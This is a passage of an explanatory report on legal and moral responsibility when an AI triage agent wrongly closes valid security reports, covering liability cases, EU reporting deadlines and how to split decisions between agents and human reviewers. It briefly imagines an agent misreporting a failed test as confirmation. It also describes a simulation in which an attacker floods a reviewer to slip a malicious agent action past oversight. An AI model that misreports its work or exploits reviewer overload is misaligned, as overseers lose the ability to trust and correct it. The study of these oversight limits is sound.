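Matthias's point about learning applies only partly to triage agents, because it mainly concerns machines that keep learning in use, such as lifts that adapt to the traffic in a building. Elastic's agent starts every run with the same rules. The shop still can't predict each verdict, but it can measure how often the agent rejects valid reports. Matthias is right that a statistic can't guarantee against a particular error. But the executive decided to accept a certain rate of error, rather than ruling on particular reports, and she needed the statistic to make that decision.

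Matthias remarks that if an expert could check every diagnosis by a medical machine, nobody would need the machine. That point about supervision fits the reviewer's batch very well. The claim that society can't do without such machines is much less convincing here, because the shop could have let the agent summarise and rank reports without recommending bulk closures. It would then have had to pay more people or answer researchers more slowly.

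The main reply is that people can be responsible for harm they could not control at the time if they chose to take the risk. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver who knows she has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car at that moment, yet most people would hold her responsible because she chose to drive despite the risk. Delegating a decision to an agent is likewise a choice that somebody makes. The executive could have known that the agent would reject some valid reports, though she could not have known which ones.

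This reply works as long as the harm was foreseeable, and the chapter accepts that there may be a gap in responsibility when it wasn't. Suppose the developer changes the model overnight in a way nobody could have expected to affect triage, and the theft happens the next morning. It would be hard to blame anyone at the shop.

Responsibility is harder to assign when everyone acts well. Suppose the shop tests the agent properly, limits what it is allowed to close and has people check a sample, but the agent still closes one valid report in 10,000. The executive is responsible for accepting that risk, but she has done nothing wrong if the risk was reasonable. This gap does not seem peculiar to AI, since careful human analysts also miss things.

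Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. Even if nobody deserves blame, the shop can owe its customers an explanation and compensation. He notes that societies use insurance and taxes to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

In the furniture shop, too many people are responsible, rather than too few. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, the causes included a crewman sleeping while the doors stood open, the failure of anyone to check the doors, and the ship's design. Several people were to blame, and it was hard to work out how much blame each deserved. An investigation can help answer that kind of question if the records exist.

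### The reviewer as a "moral crumple zone"

A company under pressure can easily blame the person who clicked to close the item. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people put responsibility on a human operator who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's metaphor, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

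Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Early news coverage blamed the operators, who had shut off emergency cooling pumps. They did make that mistake, but the control room had no direct reading of the water level in a critical tank, and managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters. Her most recent case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not charge Uber.

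Elish also describes a case where the blame fell on the manufacturer instead. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine to give patients massive overdoses. The technician's screen indicated that the machine had not delivered the dose, so she could not know otherwise unless a patient felt pain. When the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

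The furniture shop's reviewer falls between these cases. Unlike the Therac-25 technician, he knew something was wrong, because he had not read the reports. He could have refused to approve them or told his manager that the batch was too large. But if the shop gave him 20 minutes for 200 closures, he had six seconds for each. A careful person in his place would also have missed the report, unless they had refused to do the job as the shop designed it. Blaming him for the theft would therefore be a clear example of what Elish describes. He is responsible for the smaller fault of recording a review that did not happen.

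If the reviewer had received ten closures and two hours to check them, he would have had real control, and the agent's involvement would not excuse him. So an investigator needs to know how much time and information the reviewer had before deciding whether he is a scapegoat.

Elish chose a few famous accidents and studied mainly American press coverage, so her work does not show how often this happens. She also leaves legal liability aside. The law usually requires the employer rather than the reviewer to pay damages, but the reviewer can still lose his job.

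### When ignoring a report is itself a fault

The clearest legal precedents come from regulators, who have pursued companies for mishandling warnings. None of these cases involved a language-model agent.

The main US regulator is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers. The FTC has used a mandate dating to 1914 to build up a body of "reasonable" security practices, according to a review of its cases by DFRLab (2024). In 2013, the FTC charged the phone maker HTC America with several security failures, including having no process to receive and act on vulnerability reports from outsiders. HTC agreed to fix the flaws and to have independent assessments every two years for 20 years.

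The case most like the furniture shop's involved Fandango, which sells cinema tickets. In December 2012, a researcher used its customer service form to report that its iPhone app did not check security certificates, so an attacker could intercept customers' data. According to the FTC's complaint, the message contained the word "password", so the customer service system treated it as a password reset request, sent automatic instructions and marked it "resolved". The FTC's *Start with Security* (2023), a guide for businesses, adds that Fandango learned of the flaw only when FTC staff contacted it.

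A keyword rule closed this message automatically. A modern agent would almost certainly understand the message, but the FTC's objection would still apply. The FTC criticised Fandango for relying on a general complaints system with no effective way for security reports to reach the right employees.

In later cases, companies received warnings and handled them badly. In *FTC Says Listen Up When Vulnerability Reports Come In*, Denvil and Otto describe a settlement with the router maker ASUS in which unaddressed reports were one of the FTC's main concerns. In its case against CafePress, an online seller of customised goods, the FTC alleged that the company fixed a flaw after a warning but failed for months to properly investigate the theft of customer data. A foreign government had also told the company about the theft. According to the law firm WSGR, the complaint also listed the lack of a procedure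 for outside vulnerability reports. CafePress's former owner agreed to pay $500,000 to victims.

At First American, a title insurer, people made almost the same mistake as the furniture shop's agent. The New York Department of Financial Services (2020) alleged that a flaw had exposed tens of millions of documents, including bank statements and Social Security numbers, for more than four years. The company's own security test found the flaw in December 2018, but the exposure lasted until May 2019. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *N.Y. Department of Financial Services Announces Cybersecurity Charges*, staff rated the flaw "low", looked at only ten of the exposed documents and did not follow their security team's advice to investigate further. Cybersecurity Dive reports that First American settled for $1 million.

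The largest penalty in these cases followed a slow response to an alert, again by people. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million. Capita received a high-priority alert within ten minutes of a break-in but took 58 hours to isolate the infected device (ICO, *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people*, 2025). Its target was one hour, and it often had only one analyst per shift (Ropes & Gray, *UK's ICO Issues a £14 Million Fine for Poor Data Security*). The regulator also found that staff had not classified or escalated the alert properly (Inside Privacy, *ICO Fines Capita £14 Million Over 2023 Data Breach*).

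These cases are limited as precedents. An FTC complaint is an allegation, and companies that settle with the agency do not admit breaking the law. Capita did admit liability, but it had other failings too. The regulators objected to poor systems rather than a single wrong decision, so a furniture shop with a tested agent, enough reviewers and an easy way to appeal would be in a much better position than one that approves 200 closures with one click.

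### What customers would have to prove

Customers who want compensation could sue the shop for negligence. In English-speaking countries they generally have to show that the shop owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this caused a loss the law recognises.

American courts sometimes use a formula for reasonable care that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A defendant is negligent if

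cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm.

This is nearly the same as the closing rule given earlier, with review as the precaution. But Hand's formula includes harm to everyone, while a company may count only its own losses. Suppose a review costs $50, and a missed flaw would cost the shop $500,000 and its customers another $2 million. If the shop counts only its own losses, it will close a report unreviewed when the chance that it is critical is below 1 in 10,000. Including the customers' losses lowers that threshold to 1 in 50,000. A policy that saves the shop money could therefore be negligent.

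Causation may be the hardest part. If repairing the order page would have taken a month, the thief would still have had the data after three weeks, unless the shop had taken the page offline first. According to Ropes & Gray, the regulator in Capita's case concluded that isolating the device within four hours would probably have prevented the data theft. The furniture shop's customers would need similar evidence of what would have happened after a proper review.

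The shop would probably fail if it argued that the agent, not the company, made the decision. Air Canada made a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 British Columbia case. Its chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him, held it responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to pay about C$812 in damages, interest and fees.

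*Moffatt* is a small-claims tribunal decision and does not bind other courts. Moffatt won because he had relied on a false statement, but the furniture shop's customers never saw the agent's verdict, so they could not have relied on it. The researcher did see it, so her position is closer to Moffatt's, but she would have to show that she lost something by relying on it.

In the European Union, customers have a more direct route through data protection law, which entitles people to compensation when a breach of the rules harms them. In a case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that the hacked organisation has to prove its security was appropriate. The court also held that fear of personal data being misused can count as harm. Although a theft does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, an organisation that approves an agent's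 closures without reading them would have difficulty proving that its security was appropriate.

Vendors may face claims as well. In 2024, a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination case against Workday, which sells software for screening applications. The court accepted that a vendor could be liable as an employer's agent if the employer had delegated hiring decisions to its software. This was an early ruling under employment law, and it did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. Still, a vendor whose product rejects reports on its customers' behalf could face a similar argument.

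### Software as a product in EU law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Its most important change for triage agents is that software, including AI systems, counts as a product. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence, but must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

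A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. Manufacturers remain liable for defects caused by updates under their control or by a failure to supply security updates. The maker of a faulty component can also be liable, and that could include a model's developer. A contract can't remove a claimant's rights under these rules.

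The directive would probably not help most of the furniture shop's customers. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of personal data files. The thief only copied the data, and a loss of privacy is not enough by itself. Companies can't claim under the directive, so the shop could not use it to recover its own costs from the vendor.

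It could matter much more for customer complaints about physical danger. If an agent closes 30 complaints about an overheating lamp and the lamp then burns someone, that person could still claim from the lamp's manufacturer. They might also claim from the agent's vendor, if they could show that the agent was defective and that its closures led to the injury. It is uncertain whether a court would accept such an indirect link.

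### Can security officers be personally liable?

Two American cases have made heads of security worry about this. The first concerns Joe Sullivan of Uber. In 2016, hackers stole data about 57 million of the company's users and drivers while the FTC was investigating an earlier breach. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the FTC and concealing a crime. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

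The case shows that labelling a theft as a routine bug report can be a crime if the purpose is to hide the theft, but it does not show that an officer commits a crime by honestly rating a report too low. An executive who deleted the record after learning that the furniture shop's agent had closed a valid report would face far more legal risk than one who had trusted the agent too much.

In the second case, the Securities and Exchange Commission sued the software company SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, in 2023, after Russian hackers used the company's software to reach its customers. The agency argued, among other things, that the company had misclassified two earlier incidents. In 2024, a judge dismissed most of the case. He held that such errors did not by themselves show that the company's system for deciding what to disclose was deficient. He allowed a fraud claim to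 continue over a public statement that allegedly overstated the company's security. The agency dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether Brown was liable.

This is reassuring about honest mistakes in classification, but only under the securities rules the judge applied. The lesson for triage is probably to be careful with public claims. A company that tells investors or customers that "an expert reviews every report" should make sure that the claim is true.

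Executives can also face consequences even if they concealed nothing. In 2023, the FTC finalised an order against the alcohol delivery company Drizly and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, after a breach affecting about 2.5 million people. The agency alleged that both had known about security problems for two years. The order requires Rellas to set up a security programme at certain companies he may run in future. The case was settled, but it suggests that the executive who set the agent's authority may be at greater risk of regulatory action than the reviewer.

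### Records that make an answer possible

No court appears to have ruled on whether a company is negligent when a language-model agent wrongly closes a valid report, or on whether a person who approves a closure without reading the report has made a human decision. The law is also unsettled on when a model's developer owes anything to people harmed by someone else's triage. The first cases will depend heavily on evidence that companies may not be keeping.

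| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The report exactly as the agent received it, including attachments and hidden text | Whether the evidence was there, and whether somebody manipulated the agent |
| Every search and test, with its result, including those that failed | Whether the agent stopped too early or lacked access to the facts |
| The versions of the model, instructions and tools, with the dates of any changes | Whether the fault came from the developer, the vendor or the shop's own team |
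| The verdict, the stated confidence and the rule that permitted the closure | Whether the agent stayed within its authority |
| Who approved the closure, when, in how large a batch, and whether they opened the report | Whether the reviewer had a real chance to catch the error |
| Who set the agent's authority, and which test results they had seen | Whether the executive knew the risk |

Camilotti recommends recording the data the model evaluated, the thresholds it applied, the action it took and its reasoning. The reasoning is useful but the least reliable of these. The furniture shop's agent might write that it had "confirmed that other orders are inaccessible" when the log of its tests showed a single attempt that ended in an error.

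Rerunning the agent later is a poor substitute for a log, because the developer may have withdrawn the model, the order page will have changed, and some models give different answers to the same input. The agent must also be unable to overwrite the log, as with AIDA's Investigation Ledger.

Keeping every record creates risks. The researcher's report may contain screenshots of real customers' data, so the shop has to restrict who can see it and delete it when it is no longer needed. Detailed records can also help the other side in a lawsuit. But a company without them may be unable to prove that its security was appropriate. The reviewer would also be worse off, because a log with only his name and the word "approved" wouldn't show that he had six seconds per report.

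## Reporting deadlines and what an organisation is taken to know

A wrongly closed item can also make an organisation miss a legal deadline. Several laws require companies to report security incidents to an authority within hours or days, often counted from when the company becomes aware of the incident. That moment is hard to identify if only an agent has read the report.

Suppose a company sells baby monitors in the European Union and stores the footage on its own servers. At 09:00 on Monday, a customer writes that a stranger has been watching her child. She includes a link to a forum where people share footage from other families' monitors. Within a minute, a triage agent classifies the message as a weak-password problem, tells her to change her password and closes the complaint.

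At 10:00 on Friday, an employee reviewing closed complaints opens hers and follows the link. By 14:00, engineers have confirmed that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the monitor and that strangers have seen customers' footage. Did the company become aware on Monday or on Friday?

### Six clocks

| Law | Who has to report | What starts the clock | First deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), EU | Makers of software and connected devices | Becoming aware that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the product, or of a severe incident affecting its security | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notification |
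| NIS2, EU | Providers of important services, such as energy, transport and cloud computing | Becoming aware of a significant incident | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notification |
| GDPR, Article 33, EU | Controllers, meaning organisations that decide how to use personal data | Becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours |
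| DORA, EU | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Classifying an incident as major | 4 hours, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of the incident |
| SEC rule on cyber incidents, US | Public companies | Deciding that an incident is material | Four business days |
| SB 53, California | Developers of the most capable AI models | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

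The CRA's reporting duties are the newest and have applied since 11 September 2026. A final report is due 14 days after a fix is available, or within a month for a severe incident, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) lists 11 December 2027 as the start date for most of the law's other obligations.

A proposal called the Digital Omnibus would extend the GDPR reporting deadline to 96 hours and require companies to report only higher-risk breaches, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* explains. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* reports that the proposal was still in committee on 20 August 2026 and that the 72-hour limit remained binding. The proposal would also amend NIS2, according to a compromise text in the Council of the EU's *Digital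 Omnibus* (2026).

Banking and securities groups petitioned the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in May 2025 to rescind the American rule. The *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), from the securities industry body SIFMA, still cited that petition in April 2026.

### How a wrong severity label affects each clock

Under the GDPR, NIS2 and the CRA, the reporting deadline depends on what the company knows, so a low severity label does not postpone it. If the agent had written "strangers can see customers' footage, severity low" and an employee had read that on Monday, the company would have been aware on Monday. The CRA sets no severity threshold for reporting a flaw that attackers are exploiting.

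A wrong label can still hide a reportable incident by ending the investigation before anybody learns the facts. It can also mislead the company about what it has to report. NIS2 requires reports only of significant incidents, and the GDPR exempts breaches that are unlikely to put people at risk. A score designed to rate the severity of a flaw for engineers doesn't measure an incident's significance under NIS2 or the risk to people.

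The label matters more under DORA because a firm must notify its regulator within four hours of classifying an incident as major, using criteria such as the number of clients affected and the data lost. The notice is also due within 24 hours of the firm becoming aware of the incident. But if the firm first rates the incident as minor and reclassifies it after those 24 hours, it has four hours from the reclassification. A regulator could still ask why the first rating was wrong.

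The SEC's reporting period starts even later. According to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*, a public company has four business days to file after it determines that an incident is material, which roughly means important to a reasonable investor. If the baby monitor company were listed in the United States and its executives decided the incident was material on the Monday after the discovery, the filing would be due that Friday, barring a public holiday.

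An agent's low rating may keep an incident from the people who decide whether it is material. The four-day reporting period doesn't start until they decide that it is, but the company must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. When the SEC (2023) adopted the rule, it warned companies against putting off the decision by extending their deadlines for assessing severity or loosening their criteria for telling management. The warning presumably also covers reconfiguring a triage agent for that purpose.

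### What "aware" means in the official guidance

The European Commission's *CRA draft guidance* of March 2026 gives the fullest account of when a manufacturer is taken to know about a problem. The manufacturer should immediately assess any suspicious event that it detects or that somebody else brings to its attention. It becomes aware when, after this initial assessment, it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product or that a severe incident has compromised the product's security.

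The final guidance keeps this test, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The guidance isn't binding, but Jones Day expects enforcement authorities to consult it. The Commission aligned the test with the EU's guidelines on personal data breaches and with its own NIS2 regulation, *Cybersecurity measures and significant incidents for relevant entities* (2024), which covers cloud and managed security providers, among others.

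The data breach guidelines allow a short investigation before the reporting deadline starts to run. A company that detects a possible intrusion may check whether the intruder reached personal data, and it isn't considered aware of a breach during that check. But if an outsider supplies clear evidence that the company has disclosed personal data, the company is considered aware without further investigation.

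A company can't delay notification until it knows everything about a breach. Wyrick Robbins' *5 Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Final Guidelines* notes that the European Data Protection Board does not expect companies to finish assessing the risk before they notify. Companies also have a duty to act on any initial alert. If a company doesn't act in time and a breach did occur, a regulator could treat this as a failure to notify.

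### Does the agent's reading count?

None of this guidance addresses AI agents, and no regulator or court appears to have ruled on whether an organisation counts as aware of a report's contents once its agent has read it.

The first reason to count from Monday is that the company chose to let an agent read its complaints. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* points out that manufacturers don't control how they learn of a problem, and that a customer complaint can start the reporting period just as a media report can. If a message counted only after a person had opened it, a company could postpone its deadlines by leaving messages unopened.

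The company would also struggle to explain what happened on Monday, when it had to assess the complaint immediately. If it says the agent did this, it is treating the agent's work as its own and can hardly deny knowing what the agent read. If it says the agent's reading doesn't count, then nobody assessed the complaint for four days.

The case for Friday is that awareness requires reasonable certainty, and on Monday neither the agent nor any employee had it. The agent concluded that the customer had a weak password. Even if the law attributes that conclusion to the company, the company would have believed that there was no breach. The data breach guidelines also seem to assume that a person reads information about security events, since they tell companies to direct it to a responsible person and to report breaches to management.

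*Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a contract case in Singapore's Court of Appeal, offers some support for treating Friday as the day the baby monitor company learned of the complaint. The court had to decide what a company knew when its trading program made deals that no person had seen, and it looked at what the programmer knew up to the time of the deals. On that approach, the baby monitor company did not know about the complaint on Monday. But the trading program followed fixed rules and had no reports to assess, and the case did not concern a law that requires prompt investigation.

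The answer may depend on what the agent wrote. If it recorded that strangers could see the footage and then closed the complaint as unimportant, the case for treating the company as aware on Monday is strong, because the agent had recognised the breach. If it recorded only a weak password, attributing its conclusion to the company isn't enough to show awareness of a breach. A regulator would have to argue that the forum link was clear evidence in itself, or that a prompt assessment would have revealed the breach on Monday. Both arguments seem plausible here, but they would be much less plausible if the customer had written only that her monitor was "acting strangely".

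Using a vendor's agent probably wouldn't change this. Under the GDPR, a processor (an outside firm that handles personal data on a controller's behalf) must tell the controller without undue delay after discovering a breach, and the controller is in principle aware once told. This rule would apply if the vendor's own systems leaked the complaints. But on Monday the vendor's agent was reading evidence of a breach on the company's servers. The customer had written to the company directly, so the company can't easily say that nobody told it.

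AI developers face a similar question under SB 53. Under the enacted law, the 15-day reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, although in a California Legislature analysis of the bill it ran from the incident. As described earlier, OpenAI lets investigative agents decide which alerts about its models need a person's attention. If an agent wrongly dismisses an alert about an incident, the law doesn't specify whether the developer has discovered that incident. OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach doesn't settle the question, because its staff already knew about the breach.

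SB 53 will rarely apply to an ordinary triage error, because the critical safety incidents it covers are grave events, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The law can cover models that a developer uses only internally. The EU's AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models, but only once a model is on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that this may exclude the unreleased model that carried out most of that attack.

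### The latest lawful time on each reading

The baby monitor company has to report under both the CRA and the GDPR. Its engineers needed four hours to confirm the problem on Friday, so the middle row is based on the assumption that a prompt assessment on Monday would also have taken four hours.

| When the company became aware | CRA early warning due | CRA fuller notification and GDPR notification due |
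|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00, when the agent read the complaint | Tuesday 09:00 | Thursday 09:00 |
| Monday 13:00, when a prompt assessment would have confirmed it | Tuesday 13:00 | Thursday 13:00 |
| Friday 14:00, when people were reasonably certain | Saturday 14:00 | Monday 14:00 |

On either of the Monday readings, the company had missed every deadline in the table before any employee opened the complaint. On the Friday reading, it can still meet all of them, but someone has to send a notice on Saturday. If the forum link was so clear that opening it was enough to start the clock, the clock started at 10:00 on Friday, and each deadline in the last row is four hours earlier. EU rules on counting time limits might extend these deadlines slightly, but a company would be unwise to rely on that.

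These deadlines are outer limits. Both laws require notification without undue delay, so a company that could have notified on Friday afternoon shouldn't wait until Monday just because the 72 hours haven't run out.

The choice between Monday and Friday probably matters less under the GDPR than it appears to in the table. A regulator that accepted Friday could still find that the company had failed to act on the first alert, or that its security measures were inadequate. Failing to notify can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Notifying on Saturday would therefore be sensible, but it wouldn't excuse the four-day delay.

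Those days of delay also keep customers from protecting themselves. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires a manufacturer to tell affected users about the problem and, where necessary, how to reduce the harm. If parents had been told on Monday, they could have unplugged their monitors.

A reporter whose complaint the agent has closed can also tell one of the national incident-response teams that the CRA designates to receive reports. If she reports that attackers are exploiting the flaw, the team must inform the manufacturer without undue delay. The manufacturer would then have received the same warning twice, the second time from a public body, and would find it much harder to defend closing her complaint.

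### Time stamps

The company will have to prove its own account of when it learned of a problem. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the EU's reporting platform opened without a field for when a manufacturer became aware that attackers were exploiting a flaw. For a severe incident, the platform asks for the time of detection instead. A company that enters Monday as the time of detection and notifies on Saturday will need to explain the gap.

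The records described in the previous section show what the agent saw and did. For deadlines, a company also needs the times when:

- the item arrived and the agent first read it;
- the agent recorded each finding and closed the item;
- a person first opened it and began to assess it;
- a named person decided that the facts were reasonably certain;
- the company classified the incident or decided that it was material;
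- each notice went out.

Addleshaw Goddard advises manufacturers to decide in advance what counts as becoming aware and who makes that assessment. If no one is named, the company may have to reconstruct the decision from chat messages, and employees may give different times. It could then struggle to show that its engineers became certain only on Friday.

### Which items a person must see within hours

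Because nobody knows how a regulator would treat the agent's reading, the safe course is to count from the item's arrival. A person must then see it within

deadline − time to investigate − time to prepare the notice.

If investigation takes four hours and the notice takes two, a person must see a possible CRA incident within 24 − 4 − 2 = 18 hours. If the report arrives at 18:00 on Friday, someone must read it by noon on Saturday. For an incident that falls only under the GDPR, the limit is 72 − 4 − 2 = 66 hours. That covers an ordinary weekend but not a three-day one, since there are 87 hours between 18:00 on Friday and 09:00 on Tuesday.

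This rule should depend on the allegation in each item rather than on the agent's severity rating, which may be wrong. A person at the baby monitor company should see any message whose sender claims that somebody is exploiting a flaw in the product or that an outsider has obtained personal data. Picking out these messages is easier for the agent than deciding whether the claims are true, though it will still miss some. If 20 of 1,000 daily complaints contain such a claim and each takes ten minutes to read, reading them takes a little over three hours a day.

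Reports are commonly closed because the product is no longer supported or the report is a duplicate, but neither reason removes the duty to notify. Elastic's agent, for example, checks whether the company still supports the affected version, but Addleshaw Goddard notes that CRA reporting continues after support ends. With duplicates, the company may have known about a flaw for weeks without having to notify anyone, until a second report shows that attackers are using it. An agent that merges the two reports because they describe the same flaw would discard the evidence of attacks, which is what starts the reporting period.

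The same rule wouldn't work for security alerts, because nearly every alert suggests a possible intrusion and people can't read them all. Under the guidance, an alert only starts an assessment, which allows some flexibility. A SOC could apply the 18-hour limit only to alerts suggesting that an intruder has reached personal data or the systems that build customers' products, and exempt those where the agent has found positive evidence that the activity was legitimate.

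When the reviewer is unsure, early notification is usually the safer choice in Europe. The data breach guidelines say there is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach. Under the CRA, notifying does not in itself increase a company's liability, and a bank that reports a major incident under DORA can later reclassify it as non-major. An SEC filing, however, is public and can move the share price, so a company has more reason to establish the facts before it files.

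## When an agent may decide and when a person must

Reporting deadlines determine which items a person must see within hours. For everything else, an organisation has to choose how much the agent may decide alone.

### Three ways to divide the work

The most cautious choice is to have a person decide every item, which most of the security staff interviewed by Thurner and colleagues preferred. A person may know something that no log contains, such as a colleague's plan to move the backups this weekend. The main danger is that people approve the agent's verdicts without checking them, so the organisation pays for reviews that don't reduce the agent's errors.

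One compromise is to let the agent close the clear cases and give people the rest. Microsoft sells an agent that does this for phishing reports, which are emails that employees flag as possible fraud. It closes the emails it judges harmless so that analysts can spend their time on the ones it judges malicious. But the agent's worst errors are critical items that it mistakes for harmless ones, and it closes those without anyone reading them.

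Others would let the agent decide everything while people supervise its rules and results. Steve Tidwell, a security director in the aerospace industry, argues for this in Security Management's *The Authority Gap*. He thinks nobody can audit reasoning at machine speed, so a person who has to approve each step adds delay and ends up approving steps without really checking them. He would extend the agent's authority in stages, with people approving every recommendation at first. The weakness is that a wrongly closed alert often has no visible effect until the damage is done, so supervisors would depend on audits of closed alerts.

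One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that acting late is riskier than acting on a model's mistake. If a model locks an account by accident, an administrator can unlock it the next day. That is a good argument for letting an agent lock accounts, because the user will complain if the decision is wrong, but it doesn't justify letting the agent close alerts, where nobody will complain about a wrong decision. An organisation can therefore sensibly use all three arrangements for different decisions.

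### When to hand an item over

Researchers have studied since at least 1970 when a program should decline to decide, which they call the reject option. The classic answer is Chow's rule, which *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states formally. Suppose a wrong verdict costs 1 and handing the item over costs *c*. The program should decide only if

probability of its most likely verdict > 1 − *c*.

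If handing a case to a person is a twentieth as bad as making an error, the program has to be more than 95 per cent sure before it decides on its own. The closing rule given earlier uses the same reasoning, but there a miss is far worse than a false alarm.

Chow's rule is optimal only if the program knows the true probabilities, and agents' stated confidence is a poor substitute. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two reasons for declining to decide. An item is ambiguous if the available facts fit more than one verdict, as when a backup and a data theft leave the same traces. More training won't help if the deciding fact isn't in the data. An item is novel if it differs too much from the program's training data. A separate filter can catch novel items before they reach the program, so it doesn't depend on the program's confidence.

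Chow's rule also gives handing over a fixed cost, however good the person who receives the item is. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replace that cost with the person's own chance of error, an approach called learning to defer. If all errors cost the same, the system should hand an item over when

chance that the agent is right ≤ chance that the person is right.

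Low confidence is therefore not a sufficient reason for an agent to hand over an alert. If the agent has an 85 per cent chance of judging an obscure network alert correctly and the analyst has a 75 per cent chance, the agent should keep it. On another alert, the agent has a 95 per cent chance, but the analyst knows about this weekend's backup plans and has a 99 per cent chance. That alert should go to the analyst, although the agent is more confident about it than about the first.

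In triage, a miss costs much more than a false alarm, so the comparison becomes

*p* × (share of critical items the reviewer catches) × (cost of a miss) > (cost of a review),

where *p* is again the probability that the item is critical. If this holds, a person should read the item.

The reviewer's share is hard to estimate because reviewers differ. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026), three analysts triaged the same 2,000 alerts. One escalated 62 per cent, and the others 24 and 17 per cent. Sessions lasted about 45 minutes, so if each covered a full set of alerts, the analysts had under two seconds per alert. They might have agreed more with more time, but analysts working on many real queues are rushed too.

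### Why a tired reviewer changes the rule

Suppose 200 alerts arrive in a shift and four are critical. A reviewer who reads 50 alerts carefully catches 90 per cent of the critical ones among them. If she has to read all 200 in the same shift, she catches 40 per cent.

| What she reads | Critical alerts that reach her | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| The top 50, with a good ranking | 3 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
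| The top 50, with a random ranking | 1 | 0.9 | 3.1 |

If the agent ranks the alerts well, the reviewer can nearly halve the number of critical alerts she misses by reading only the top quarter of the list. This shorter list is better than the full one only if it contains at least 44 per cent of the critical alerts. If the ranking is useless, she should read every alert, even when she is tired.

Fatigue also raises the limit for closing a single item. At the prices used earlier, review by someone who catches 40 per cent of critical items is worthwhile only if *p* is above 1 in 4,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 for a perfect reviewer. The true limit is higher still, because each extra item makes the reviewer worse at judging the others.

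Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions that a coding agent might take. In one version, the reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20 per cent. When the system escalated every action, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42 per cent when it escalated 64 per cent of the actions.

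Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue. In addition, two thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous, so the best escalation rate in an ordinary triage queue is probably much lower than 64 per cent. Still, the simulation shows why flooding is dangerous. When an attacker hid one malicious action among 50 harmless ones, a system that escalated 88 per cent of routine actions let it through 40 per cent of the time. A system that escalated 26 per cent kept the reviewer fresh and stopped the attack until the attacker added about 100 harmless actions.

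A system can also adjust which cases it hands to a person as the shift goes on. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) trained a program to account for how many cases the person had already handled. It was more accurate than methods that assume a constant human error rate, but it was tested on images with simulated people. Before using this approach, a SOC would have to measure how its own analysts' accuracy changes over a shift.

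### What an approval click adds

The most relevant experiment on over-reliance, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), tested Microsoft's phishing agent. It had 167 professional analysts each judge 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. One group worked without the agent. Another saw its verdicts and short explanations, with the emails it classified as malicious at the top. A third group saw the emails in the same order but did not know an agent was involved.

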